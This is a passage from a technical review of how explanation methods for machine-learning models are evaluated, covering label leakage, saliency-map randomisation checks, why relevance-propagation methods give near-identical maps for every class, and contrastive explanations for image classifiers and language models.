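The more serious weakness is label leakage, where an explanation reveals the outcome without explaining it. Suppose every refused applicant reads "your application did not meet our criteria" and every approved one reads "your application met our criteria". A second classifier would recover the decision from these sentences every time, though neither gives a reason for it.

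Attributions that satisfy additive completeness can leak the outcome through their total. A second classifier could recover the decision by adding them up, even if the method had divided the total among the wrong features. Nauta and Seifert warn that the outline of a mask, which hides part of an image, can also reveal the class to a model. The shape of a highlighted region could reveal the outcome in the same way, whatever the region contains.

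Researchers can detect this by training a control classifier on the total alone, or on the outline alone. If it does as well as the classifier trained on the full explanation, the high score is not evidence that the rest of the explanation is informative.

### Two refused applicants

Suppose the bank refuses a salaried applicant with a low income and a long account history, and a self-employed applicant with a high income and a short account history. The table shows how four explanation methods would perform if each treated all other applicants from the two populations the same way.

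| Reasons given (salaried / self-employed) | Different? | Outcome recoverable? | Population recoverable? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income / low income | No | Yes | No | First only |
| Random numbers / random numbers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Low income / bad postcode | Yes | Yes | Yes | First only |
| Low income / short account history | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The blanket reason, "low income", passes target discriminativeness because it always signals a refusal, even when the applicant's income is high. Testing whether the reason identifies the applicant's population exposes this fault, but it doesn't expose the false postcode reason. Checking that reason against the model does, because changing the self-employed applicant's postcode doesn't change the refusal, while lengthening the account history turns it into an approval.

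Correct explanations can also score poorly on tests of whether they cluster by outcome. Suppose a salaried applicant and a self-employed applicant are both refused. The attributions for "approve" are −3 for income and 0 for account history for the salaried applicant, and 0 and −3 for the self-employed one. The L2 distance between these explanations is about 4.2. The explanation for an approved self-employed applicant, with attributions of 0 and +3, is just as far from the salaried applicant's. Distance alone therefore doesn't favor grouping the two refusals together, although Honegger's stability axiom for classes requires it.

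The form of the explanation also has to stay fixed. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) illustrates six strategies for explaining one loan refusal, some focused on a few features and others covering all the relevant factors. If the two applicants received explanations in different forms, the contrast between the explanations could come entirely from the form.

### Comparisons between groups of patients

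Recent medical studies come close to testing whether different populations get different explanations, but they mostly measure other properties. *Interpretability in healthcare* compares six methods on healthcare data and measures separability between individual inputs rather than populations. LIME again did worst on identity. *Explainability in action*, published in July 2026, evaluates explanations for patients on measures such as fidelity, consistency and robustness. It is designed to compare individual cases, not to draw conclusions about populations.

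*A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods* (April 2026) used six methods to find the 100 genes that mattered most to models predicting survival in 15 cancer types. It then retrained the models on different parts of the data for the same cancer and measured how much the gene lists overlapped, using the Kuncheva index. This index corrects for chance, so 0 is the overlap expected from random lists and 1 is a perfect match.

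These results would make it hard to compare explanations between cancers. The least stable method, PFI, had a median score of about 0.02, so its lists for a single cancer overlapped barely more than random ones. Different PFI lists for two cancers would therefore not be evidence that the models relied on different genes. For lower-grade glioma, a brain cancer, the best result was a median above 0.41, from DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. Even then, much of each list changed when the training data changed, and a difference between cancers would have to exceed that variation to be meaningful.

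## Which methods give nearly the same explanation for every outcome, and why?

Some widely used methods produce clear, convincing heatmaps that hardly change when the user asks about a different class. Most of them work backwards through the network from the chosen class's score to the pixels, and lose the information about which class they started from along the way. Researchers first explained this for two methods in 2018 and then found the same fault in many more.

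### Methods that redraw the photograph

Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet produce sharper maps than the plain gradient does, but their maps look almost the same for every class. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel argue that both effects occur because the two methods partly reconstruct the input image, whichever class the user chose.

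The methods differ in how they treat ReLUs, units that output zero whenever the weighted sum of their inputs is negative. The plain gradient sends a signal back from the class score and drops it at every unit that output zero. DeconvNet drops the signal wherever the signal is negative. Guided backpropagation drops it in both cases.

Nie and colleagues began with a small, untrained convolutional network with random weights. The network compares each small patch of the image with many filters, which are grids of weights the same size as the patch. For each patch, guided backpropagation adds up filters that responded to it, each multiplied by a positive number. A random filter responds only if it is at least slightly similar to the patch, so the sum looks like the patch. Repeating this for every patch reconstructs the whole image. The choice of class affects only which of the responding filters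 are included in the sum, and this makes little difference when there are enough filters.

The plain gradient uses the same filters but multiplies some by positive and some by negative numbers, so their contributions cancel out and leave noise. DeconvNet also produces noise in this small network, because it includes filters that didn't respond to the patch. If the network has max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, mostly filters that responded are selected, so DeconvNet starts to reconstruct the image too.

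The experiments agreed with these predictions. In a random network with 256 filters, only guided backpropagation gave a recognisable picture of a tabby cat, and adding max-pooling made DeconvNet's picture recognisable too. Patch size also matters, because smaller patches take fewer filters to reconstruct. In a fully connected network, where every unit takes in the whole image, 70,000 hidden units gave a worse reconstruction than 64 filters did in the convolutional network.

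The proof covers only random weights. For trained networks, Nie and colleagues rely on approximations and on measurements from VGG-16, a standard image classifier. Trained filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges, so the reconstruction is partial and tends to show the outlines of objects. Signals from different units in the first fully connected layer produce nearly the same pattern when they reach the image, so choosing another class mostly rescales the map.

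Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the maps from guided backpropagation and DeconvNet stayed almost the same.

### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed two tests that keep the class fixed and damage the model. If an explanation describes what a model has learned, destroying that learning should change the explanation.

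The weight test replaces the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, then does the same to the next layer, and so on down to the input. Each stage includes a comparison of the new map with the original. Another version of the test randomises a single layer and leaves the rest intact.

The label test compared the maps of a network trained on the real labels with those of a second network trained on shuffled labels. The second network was trained until it was more than 95% accurate on its training images, which it could achieve only by memorising, and it did no better than chance on new images. If an explanation of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

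Both tests compare models rather than outcomes, but the weight test also gives evidence about target sensitivity. The last layer of a classifier has a separate set of weights for each class, so explaining a different class means starting from a different set. If a map stays the same when random numbers replace those weights, it will probably stay the same when the class changes. But a method whose maps change with the weights could still produce the same map for two classes.

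Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. For a network trained to estimate children's bone age from X-rays, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map with trained weights as with completely random ones.

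Sixt and colleagues later found that a bug in the code behind these results had kept some maps identical even after the early layers were randomised. Their own experiments still confirmed the main finding, that guided backpropagation's map stays the same when the last layer is randomised.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model. Its output closely resembled the maps from guided backpropagation. People may therefore accept a map as an explanation because it outlines the right object, which an edge detector can also do.

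The result for integrated gradients was less clear. This method averages the gradient along a path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the real input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. After randomisation, the shape of a bird was still visible in its maps. The correlation with the original maps stayed high when the researchers ignored plus and minus signs, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

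Sundararajan and Taly (2018) had already raised this point in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, a reply to a paper by Adebayo and colleagues. They found that attributions from trained and random networks were uncorrelated once they kept the signs and left out pixels that get zero by construction. With a black reference image, for example, a black pixel gets zero whatever the weights are.

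In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) likewise traced the similarity to multiplying by the input, which copies the input's structure into the map. They also found that conclusions from images did not carry over directly to text.

### Why the starting class stops mattering

Sixt and colleagues found that many more methods fail the weight test, and they proved why one group of them does. These methods assign relevance to the chosen class and pass it down layer by layer. They divide each unit's relevance among the units below it in proportion to their positive contributions. If three units contribute 4, 2 and −3, the first gets two thirds of the relevance, the second one third and the third none.

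The shares for a whole layer form a matrix with no negative entries. To produce the map, the method starts with a vector that picks out one class and multiplies it by each layer's matrix in turn. Each multiplication mixes the relevance of different units, and because no entry is negative, the mixing can only bring the vectors for different classes closer together.

Suppose a network has two classes and two units in every layer, and each layer's matrix has rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). The relevance then changes as follows.

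| Layers passed | Starting from class A | Starting from class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.667) |
| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) |
| 3 | (0.519, 0.481) | (0.481, 0.519) |
| 5 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) |

The gap between the two classes shrinks to a third of its size at every layer. After five layers it is about 0.004, too small to see in a heatmap.

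In the limit, the product of the matrices has rank 1, so all its columns are multiples of a single vector, and it turns every starting vector into a multiple of that vector. The class can then affect only the overall size or sign of the map, and researchers usually remove differences in size when they rescale maps for display.

The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The second condition excludes networks in which units pass their relevance down channels that never mix. Convolutional layers are partly separated in this way, because each unit draws on only a small area of the image, and Sixt and colleagues expect them to converge more slowly than fully connected layers.

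Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the researchers also measured how far the convergence goes. They passed pairs of random relevance vectors back through the network and calculated the cosine similarity of each resulting pair, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. They did this for 200 ImageNet photographs on VGG-16 and on ResNet-50, a deeper network.

| Method | What it passes back | Converged? |
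|---|---|---|
| LRP (α1β0), deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation | Positive contributions only | Yes, as the theorem predicts |
| LRP (α2β1) | Positive contributions, counted twice, minus negative ones | Yes |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Signals along directions estimated from the data | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad | The gradient, with negative or small values removed | Yes |
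| LRP-z | All contributions with their signs | No |
| DeepLIFT | Positive and negative relevance, which can turn into each other | No |

LRP stands for layer-wise relevance propagation, and the letters and numbers after it identify versions of the rule. Almost all the methods that converged reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. Convergence didn't require a deep network, since the median similarity for LRP (α1β0) was above 0.999999 on a network of only six layers.

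The theorem fully explains only the first row of the table. For PatternAttribution, Sixt and colleagues combined theory with measurements from a single set of patterns. Guided backpropagation and its relatives fail for a different reason. They remove negative values at each step, which makes the backward pass non-linear. Nie and colleagues' theory covers two of these three methods.

DeepLIFT compares the network's response to the real input with its response to a reference input. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but relevance changes sign when it passes through a negative weight, so the two mix. Sixt and colleagues tested whether this mixing keeps DeepLIFT from converging to nearly the same explanation for every outcome. They built a version in which the two could not mix, and it converged.

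Negative entries can preserve the difference between classes. For example, the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) rotates every vector by 90 degrees, so two starting vectors at right angles stay at right angles through any number of layers. But negative entries don't guarantee this, since LRP (α2β1) has them and still gives nearly the same explanation for every outcome.

Some engineers use LRP-z for the last, fully connected layers and a positive rule for the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the maps from this mixture changed when Sixt and colleagues randomised the weights, but mostly because whole areas of the map became stronger or weaker, while the details within each area stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the mixture didn't solve the problem.

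Researchers missed this weakness partly because most test photographs contain only one kind of object. If a picture shows only a cat, a map that always outlines the cat looks right. Sixt and colleagues add that the fault may do little harm in some uses, such as brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where low-level local features predict the disease and the scan contains no competing evidence.

SplitLRP, introduced in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), has the same weakness. It divides a network into streams with non-negative weight matrices. When the researchers randomised the last three layers of VGG-16, only one of their similarity measures, SSIM, showed a change in SplitLRP's maps. They attribute this to the non-negative matrices, which they say make the gradient explode.

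### Is randomisation a fair test?

A saliency map can change little when the network is randomised, even if the method is sound. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task distorted the original results. For example, each picture in the handwritten digits dataset shows one digit on an empty background. A trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, in which case their similar maps would both be correct.

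Researchers designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to different features from a random one. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the damage. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained the network to name only the object from a chosen group, in this case the espresso. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. For the trained network, it highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon.

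This shows that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, but it doesn't show that the method's maps depend on the chosen class. Nie and colleagues had already found that trained convolutional layers determine which parts of the image the method reconstructs. A network that isn't trained to identify the baboon can learn to filter it out in those layers, and the map would then leave out the baboon whichever class the user chose. A direct test would use a network that recognises both objects and compare the maps for each.

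Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further objections. One is that noise scores very well. SSIM depends on how two maps vary together, so two maps of unrelated noise score close to zero, which counts as a perfect result. Gradient maps of deep networks are often noisy, which may partly explain their success. The objection also applies when researchers use SSIM to compare maps for two classes.

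They also object that randomising the top layers leaves much of the model's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the lake affect the output, so a correct map will leave it out both before and after randomisation. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential after randomisation. By Binder and colleagues' formula, if one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, random weights give the weaker group the larger positive contribution at most about 3% of the time.

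Some networks have skip connections, which carry a copy of the signal past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, the network's 1,000 class scores stayed clearly correlated with the original scores. An accurate explanation should therefore change little.

Binder and colleagues also replaced the regions that each method ranked highest with a blurred copy and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than the gradient and integrated gradients, which reversed their order in the weight test. A method can do well on this blurring test even if its explanation doesn't depend on the class. In a photograph of one object, blurring the object lowers the probability of the right answer, even if the method would have highlighted the same object for every other class.

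They conclude that randomisation tests can show whether the weights affect an explanation at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. This seems right, but the case against the converging methods still largely holds, because it also rests on Sixt and colleagues' comparison of two classes on the same unaltered network.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test with two new versions in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Both randomise the network from the input upwards, or all at once, so no trained lower layers remain beneath random ones. The first version also reduces noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image. Gradient-based methods then did worse, and the largest gap in SSIM between methods on VGG-16 shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34. Noise had therefore helped the gradient-based methods, but it explained only a small part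 of the gap.

The second version calculates each map's entropy separately, by sorting its values into bins. Entropy is higher when the values are spread more evenly across the bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy after full randomisation, so an increase from 2 to 2.5 scores 0.25. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods, and none was consistently best across their datasets and networks. This version avoids SSIM's bias towards noise, but it ignores where the values are. If the highlight moved from a cat to a dog and the values stayed the same, the score would be zero.

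### Overlap between the two likeliest classes

Grad-CAM passed the weight test and did well in Khakzar and colleagues' experiments with artificial patches, but it can still give similar maps for two classes. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer tested it and four related methods in *CASE* (2025, since revised) before proposing a contrastive alternative. All five are class activation methods, which combine the activations in one layer of the network into a heatmap and differ mainly in how they weight those activations.

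For each network, the researchers sampled 1,000 photographs from ImageNet and kept those that the network classified correctly. For each photograph, they made one map for the most likely class and one for the second most likely. They took the top 5% of pixels in each map and calculated the share that the two sets had in common. A method passed if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below 50%.

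| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet | DenseNet, different layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

A fail doesn't prove that a method ignores the class. The test assumes that the overlap is at least 50%, and a method fails if the data don't contradict this. The p-value for Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt was 0.87, which is weak evidence either way. The other failed methods had p-values close to 1, which suggests that their overlap was above half, but two maps that share 60% of their top pixels still differ in the other 40%. Passing is also not very demanding, since the overlap only has to be clearly below 50%, and random maps would share only about 5%.

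The two most likely classes are often similar, such as two breeds of terrier, so a correct explanation may use the same evidence for both. Sixt and colleagues chose the second class at random, and Khakzar and colleagues used separate patches. Both choices made the evidence more likely to differ, which may be why Grad-CAM looks better in those experiments. Resolution could also affect how much the two maps' top pixels overlap. On ResNet-50, the layer usually used for Grad-CAM divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid, so the top 5% of pixels cover about two and a half cells. The overlap then depends largely on whether the maps peak in the same place.

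Similarity between classes can't explain the results on DenseNet, because they changed with the layer while the network stayed the same. All five methods passed when Williamson and colleagues used the last convolutional layer, but four failed when the researchers used the normalisation layer that follows it. The passes on the convolutional layer weren't due to chance in training, because all the methods passed again on five versions of DenseNet that the researchers trained from different random starting points on another dataset, CIFAR-100.

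Williamson and colleagues suggest that the convolutional layer is more selective. On average, fewer than 20 of its channels were active for a given class, compared with about 1,050 in the normalisation layer. But the last convolutional layer of this DenseNet is also much smaller, producing only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier. A map drawn from it therefore leaves out most of the evidence behind the decision, and may have gained contrast by losing completeness.

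### Transformers and language models

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. Vision transformers instead divide an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to set how much each patch draws on the others. Recent papers on these transformers have mostly repeated the weight test.

Two methods from 2025 pass the randomisation test. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* reports that randomising the attention layers from the top down destroyed the maps its method produces. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* introduces a more interpretable transformer and found low correlations between its maps before and after randomisation. Neither result shows that the maps differ between classes.

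*qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents a small vision transformer that produces its own map as part of each prediction, and the result of testing that map by randomisation depends on the measure. The cosine similarity between the maps before and after full randomisation was 0.963, which looks like a clear failure. But the top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would give, and the correlation between the patch rankings was negative.

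Cosine similarity is misleading here because the maps are smooth and have no negative values. For example, the maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) rank their three patches in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is about 0.99. Comparing only the top patches can instead exaggerate differences, because tiny fluctuations can change which patches rank highest in two maps with similar values everywhere.

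In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used randomisation to test sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to break a language model's internal activations into separate features. An automated system then describes the features in words and scores how interpretable they are. Across a wide range of Pythia model sizes, the scores were often similar for trained models and for models with random weights.

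A high average score is therefore weak evidence that the features reflect anything the model has learned, and Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely run the same analysis on a randomised model for comparison. This finding concerns only the scores, and the features themselves may still differ between the two kinds of model. It also does not show whether an explanation changes with the word the model is about to produce.

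## Does it help to explain one outcome against another?

A method can explain why a model predicted "beetle" rather than "spider" instead of producing a separate heatmap for each. Such an explanation can leave out the features the two animals share.

### Subtracting one score from the other

The simplest contrastive method attributes the difference between two scores to individual features. Suppose three features contribute 5, 3 and 1 to the score of the model's chosen outcome, and 5, 1 and 2 to the score of the foil. The differences are 0, 2 and −1. The first feature contributed most to both scores, but it explains none of the difference because it contributed equally to each. The second feature favoured the chosen outcome and the third favoured the foil. Here the contributions add up to the scores, 9 and 8, so the differences add up to the chosen outcome's lead of 1.

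This lead determines how much more probable the outcome is than the foil. When a classifier turns scores into probabilities in the usual way, the ratio of two probabilities is e raised to the difference between their scores, so a lead of 1 makes the outcome about 2.7 times as likely as the foil.

Methods that discard signs can give different results depending on whether they subtract before or after discarding them. If the gradient at a feature is 3 for the outcome and −3 for the foil, both have size 3, and subtracting the sizes gives 0. Subtracting the gradients first gives 6, which correctly shows that the feature separates the two outcomes.

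Subtraction also makes some contrastivity tests useless. Swapping the outcome and the foil reverses every sign, so Pope's ratio is as uninformative about the method as it is for models with a single score.

### Contrast inside the network

In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) found that layer-wise relevance propagation produced maps that did not discriminate between classes. They modified the method to send one signal back from the target class and another from an opposing concept, then subtract the second map from the first. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) describes a version in which all the other classes together supply the second signal. The two signals have the same total relevance, and the method sets negative results to zero.

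Subtracting one class's relevance map from the other's can recover differences that relevance propagation has almost erased. In the two-class network from the previous section, the maps after five layers were about (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502). Their difference is (0.004, −0.004), which becomes visible when rescaled for display. But rescaling also magnifies any error of similar size, so the difference becomes less reliable as the original maps converge.

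The 2019 paper gives an example of a small network where the penalties from two other classes cancel the relevance of an important unit, so the final map assigns relevance to the wrong input. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that similar classes still receive similar explanations. This is expected if the foil is a mixture of every other class, because any one similar class, such as another breed of dog, makes up very little of the mixture.

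Williamson and colleagues chose narrower foils for CASE, their contrastive version of Grad-CAM. For each class, they used a validation set to find the three classes that the network most often confuses with it. CASE calculates g, the gradient of the target class's score with respect to the activations in one layer, and c, the average of the same gradients for the three confused classes. It then removes the part of g that lies along c:

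g⊥ = g − [(g · c) / (‖c‖² + ε)] c

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. CASE combines the remaining gradient with the layer's activations, drops negative values and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

If g is (5, 3, 1) and c is (5, 1, 2), then g · c and ‖c‖² are both 30, so CASE subtracts c once and leaves (0, 2, −1), as simple subtraction would. If c were twice as long, (10, 2, 4), CASE would subtract half of it and again leave (0, 2, −1), whereas simple subtraction would give (−5, 1, −3). CASE's result therefore depends on the direction of the confused classes' gradient but not its size, and the values in its map do not add up to the gap between two scores.

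CASE was the only method to pass Williamson and colleagues' overlap test on all four networks, but the test favours it. If two classes are each other's only contrast class and their gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the similarity becomes −0.9 after CASE processes both gradients. Gradients that start out more alike therefore end up more opposed. With three contrast classes the reversal is less exact, but the formula still produces some of the contrast.

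The researchers also measured fidelity by removing the top 5% of pixels and recording how far the probability of the correct class fell. The table gives the average fall in percentage points.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 20.5 | 11.6 | 14.1 | 13.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 19.2 | 11.3 | 13.6 | 13.3 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 18.7 | 12.4 | 14.0 | 10.2 |
| LayerCAM | 16.9 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 15.4 |
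| Score-CAM | 20.6 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| Ablation-CAM | 17.0 | 11.4 | 13.4 | 13.5 |

On ConvNeXt, CASE did significantly better than LayerCAM and Ablation-CAM. None of its differences from the other methods on DenseNet or ResNet were significant. On VGG, LayerCAM and Score-CAM did significantly better than CASE, and Grad-CAM++ did significantly worse. (The paper's text lists Grad-CAM++ among the methods that beat CASE on VGG, but its figures show the opposite.)

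A contrastive method isn't necessarily at fault if hiding the features it highlights causes a smaller fall in the predicted class's probability. Hiding a tiger shark's fins might lower the probability of "tiger shark" more than hiding its stripes, even though only the stripes distinguish it from a great white. A fidelity test for contrastive explanations should therefore track the probabilities of both classes.

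Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) propose tests of this kind in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*. In one, the map shows the evidence for a foil B against the predicted class A. They remove the highlighted pixels in steps, from 10% to 90% of the image, and summarise how far A's probability exceeds B's. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, a method that combines attributions from several layers scored 25.1, Grad-CAM 22.6 and integrated gradients 13.5. However, the score doesn't subtract the initial gap between the two probabilities. If the model was already confident in A, a map of irrelevant pixels could also score well, so the scores need to be compared with those of random maps.

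### Explaining by what is missing

The reason for an outcome may be something the input lacks. A handwritten 3 would become an 8 if extra strokes closed its left side, so the gap on the left is a reason for "3" rather than "8". Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues called such absences pertinent negatives in *Explanations based on the missing* (2018). Their method searches for a small addition that would change the classification. It also finds a small set of features, called pertinent positives, that is enough by itself to produce the classification.

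Absence is easy to define for a pen stroke on blank paper, but not for an applicant's age or income. The search for a change that alters the classification also needs limits, because a network may respond to an artificial pattern that no person would recognise, as in Wagner and colleagues' example of a classification that changed from lizard to limousine. If the search accepts any change of class, the foil is whichever class is easiest to reach, which may not be the one the user wanted to compare.

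The logical framework in *Why this and not that?* can include both present and missing features. Given a description of a case and formulas for P and Q, it looks for three statements:

- θ, which is true of the case
- θ′, which would be true of an alternative case
- χ, which is true of both

Together, θ and χ must guarantee P and rule out Q, while θ′ and χ must guarantee Q and rule out P. The framework chooses the shortest set of statements. If several are equally short, it chooses the one with the longest shared part, χ.

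Suppose one classifier labels a bird a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak. Another labels a bird a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a white body with webbed feet or a grey wing. We want to explain how they classify a bird that is large and white, with a pouch, webbed feet and no grey wing.

The framework has two definitions for such a case, and they give different answers. One gives the shortest reasons: the bird is a pelican because it has a pouch, and it would be a seagull if it had no pouch, were small and had a grey wing. The other gives the smallest change to this particular bird, which would be a seagull if it were small and had no pouch. It doesn't need a grey wing, because its white body and webbed feet already meet that condition.

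These answers are guaranteed to be true of the formulas, while attributions don't have that guarantee. But someone first has to express the model as a formula, and the search is hard because several of the framework's problems are Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists generally believe makes them harder than NP-complete problems. The researchers built a prototype and demonstrated it on three case studies.

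### Why this word?

A language model selects each token (a word or part of a word) from tens of thousands of possibilities. The token has to fit both the grammar and the meaning, and an ordinary attribution mixes the evidence for the two.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, separated the reasons for a model's prediction by explaining why it chose one word rather than a specific alternative, called a foil. GPT-2, an early language model, completed "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attributions usually give the most credit to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing". The explanation for "barking" rather than "crying" pointed to "dog", and the explanation for "barking" rather than "walking" pointed to "stop".

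Yin and Neubig adapted two gradient methods and an erasure method. The erasure method removes an input token and measures how much the chosen word's lead over the foil shrinks. If removing "dog" cut the lead from 4 to 1, "dog" would score 3.

One test compared contrastive and ordinary versions of several explanation methods on pairs of sentences that differ by one word, which makes one sentence grammatical and the other ungrammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" is the evidence for "themselves" rather than "herself". Across 12 kinds of sentence and two models, the contrastive versions were generally better at finding the known evidence, and the ordinary versions did not always beat random scores. For most methods, the advantage of contrast grew with the distance between the evidence and the predicted word. The test assumes that the models rely on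 the words that determine the grammar, so it partly measures whether the explanations look right to people.

Later work applied the idea to longer texts and more realistic errors. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked why models with up to 4 billion parameters had failed at mathematics, coding, following instructions and tasks that required several actions. They looked for the first token where the answer went wrong and a replacement that would lead the model to a correct answer. They then attributed the difference between the two tokens' scores to the input and the model's internal states.

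The researchers found a suitable pair of tokens in 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark, or about a fifth of the 926 failures overall. They required the wrong token to lead by more than 1 and the replacement to correct the answer, so looser criteria would have kept more cases. Even among the selected cases, the attributions were informative for only some failures, and many errors may not be caused by a single wrong word.

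Naming two tokens to compare doesn't settle which earlier text the explanation should cover. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that has written "Le chien est" and continues with "noir". If a user wants to know why "noir" came next, the French words already written deserve much of the credit. That answer is less useful to someone who wants to know which part of the original prompt led to "noir". The paper shows that the same attribution method produces different maps for different questions.

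Researchers can test a contrastive explanation by using it to predict the effects of changing the model. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) does this for mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with only some of their subnetworks. It measures the reference token's lead over its strongest rival, changes something inside the model, and compares the actual change in the lead with the predicted one. Both tokens stay fixed, because switching to a new rival could make the measured lead jump suddenly. This test is stricter than checking whether two attribution maps differ, because random maps would pass that check but predict the changes badly.

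### Who chooses the foil?

Changing the foil can change the whole answer, even though both answers are correct. In the earlier example, an outcome with contributions of 5, 3 and 1 beat its foil because of the second feature. Against another foil with contributions of 1, 3 and 1, the differences are 4, 0 and 0, so the first feature is the only reason.

Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, uses a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton to illustrate the problem. When a journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly replied, "That's where the money is." This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing at all.

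Most methods take the foil from the model. It may be the second most likely class, the classes the model often confuses with the most likely one, or all the other classes combined. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied which foils people have in mind, with 15 short stories and 200 participants. In one story, Sally opens a window in a hot room that also has air conditioning.

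One group of about 50 people read "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose what the questioner meant from three options. Three other groups judged which option was likely to happen next, which was most similar to what did happen, and which could have happened instead. The share of people who chose each option correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (0.82), and less strongly with judgments of similarity (0.62) and of what people expected beforehand (0.58).

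If this also holds for questions about classifiers, the class most similar to the prediction is a reasonable guess at the foil but not the best one. But the stories were all about human actions, and participants could choose only from the options they were given.

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice matched the human participants' most frequent choice in 12 of the 15 stories, and GPT-5.2's matched in 10. Those of two much smaller models matched in 6 and 5. The researchers suggest that people may need to state the foil explicitly when they ask a chatbot why something happened.

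### What people gain

Yin and Neubig showed participants a text, two possible next words and, in most conditions, an explanation, and asked which word GPT-2 was more likely to have predicted. Contrastive explanations significantly improved their answers. The task suited contrastive explanations because participants only had to choose between the outcome and the foil. It did not test whether participants could predict the model's word without two options to choose from.

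Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested whether people learn from contrastive explanations. The 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. They answered 5 questions alone, then 14 with or without AI advice, then another 5 alone. The simulated AI was right 71.4% of the time.

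Ordinary explanations listed the reasons for the AI's suggestion. Contrastive explanations compared the suggested exercise with a typical human choice predicted by a second model, a random choice, or the participant's own first answer. The table shows the share of correct answers in the final round, adjusted for scores in the first round. Cohen's d is the difference from the group without AI, in standard deviations.

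| Explanation | Correct afterwards | Cohen's d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary | 39% | 0.30 (0.03 to 0.57) |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% | 0.40 (0.13 to 0.67) |
| Contrastive, own answer as foil | 43% | 0.47 (0.19 to 0.74) |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% | 0.65 (0.37 to 0.94) |

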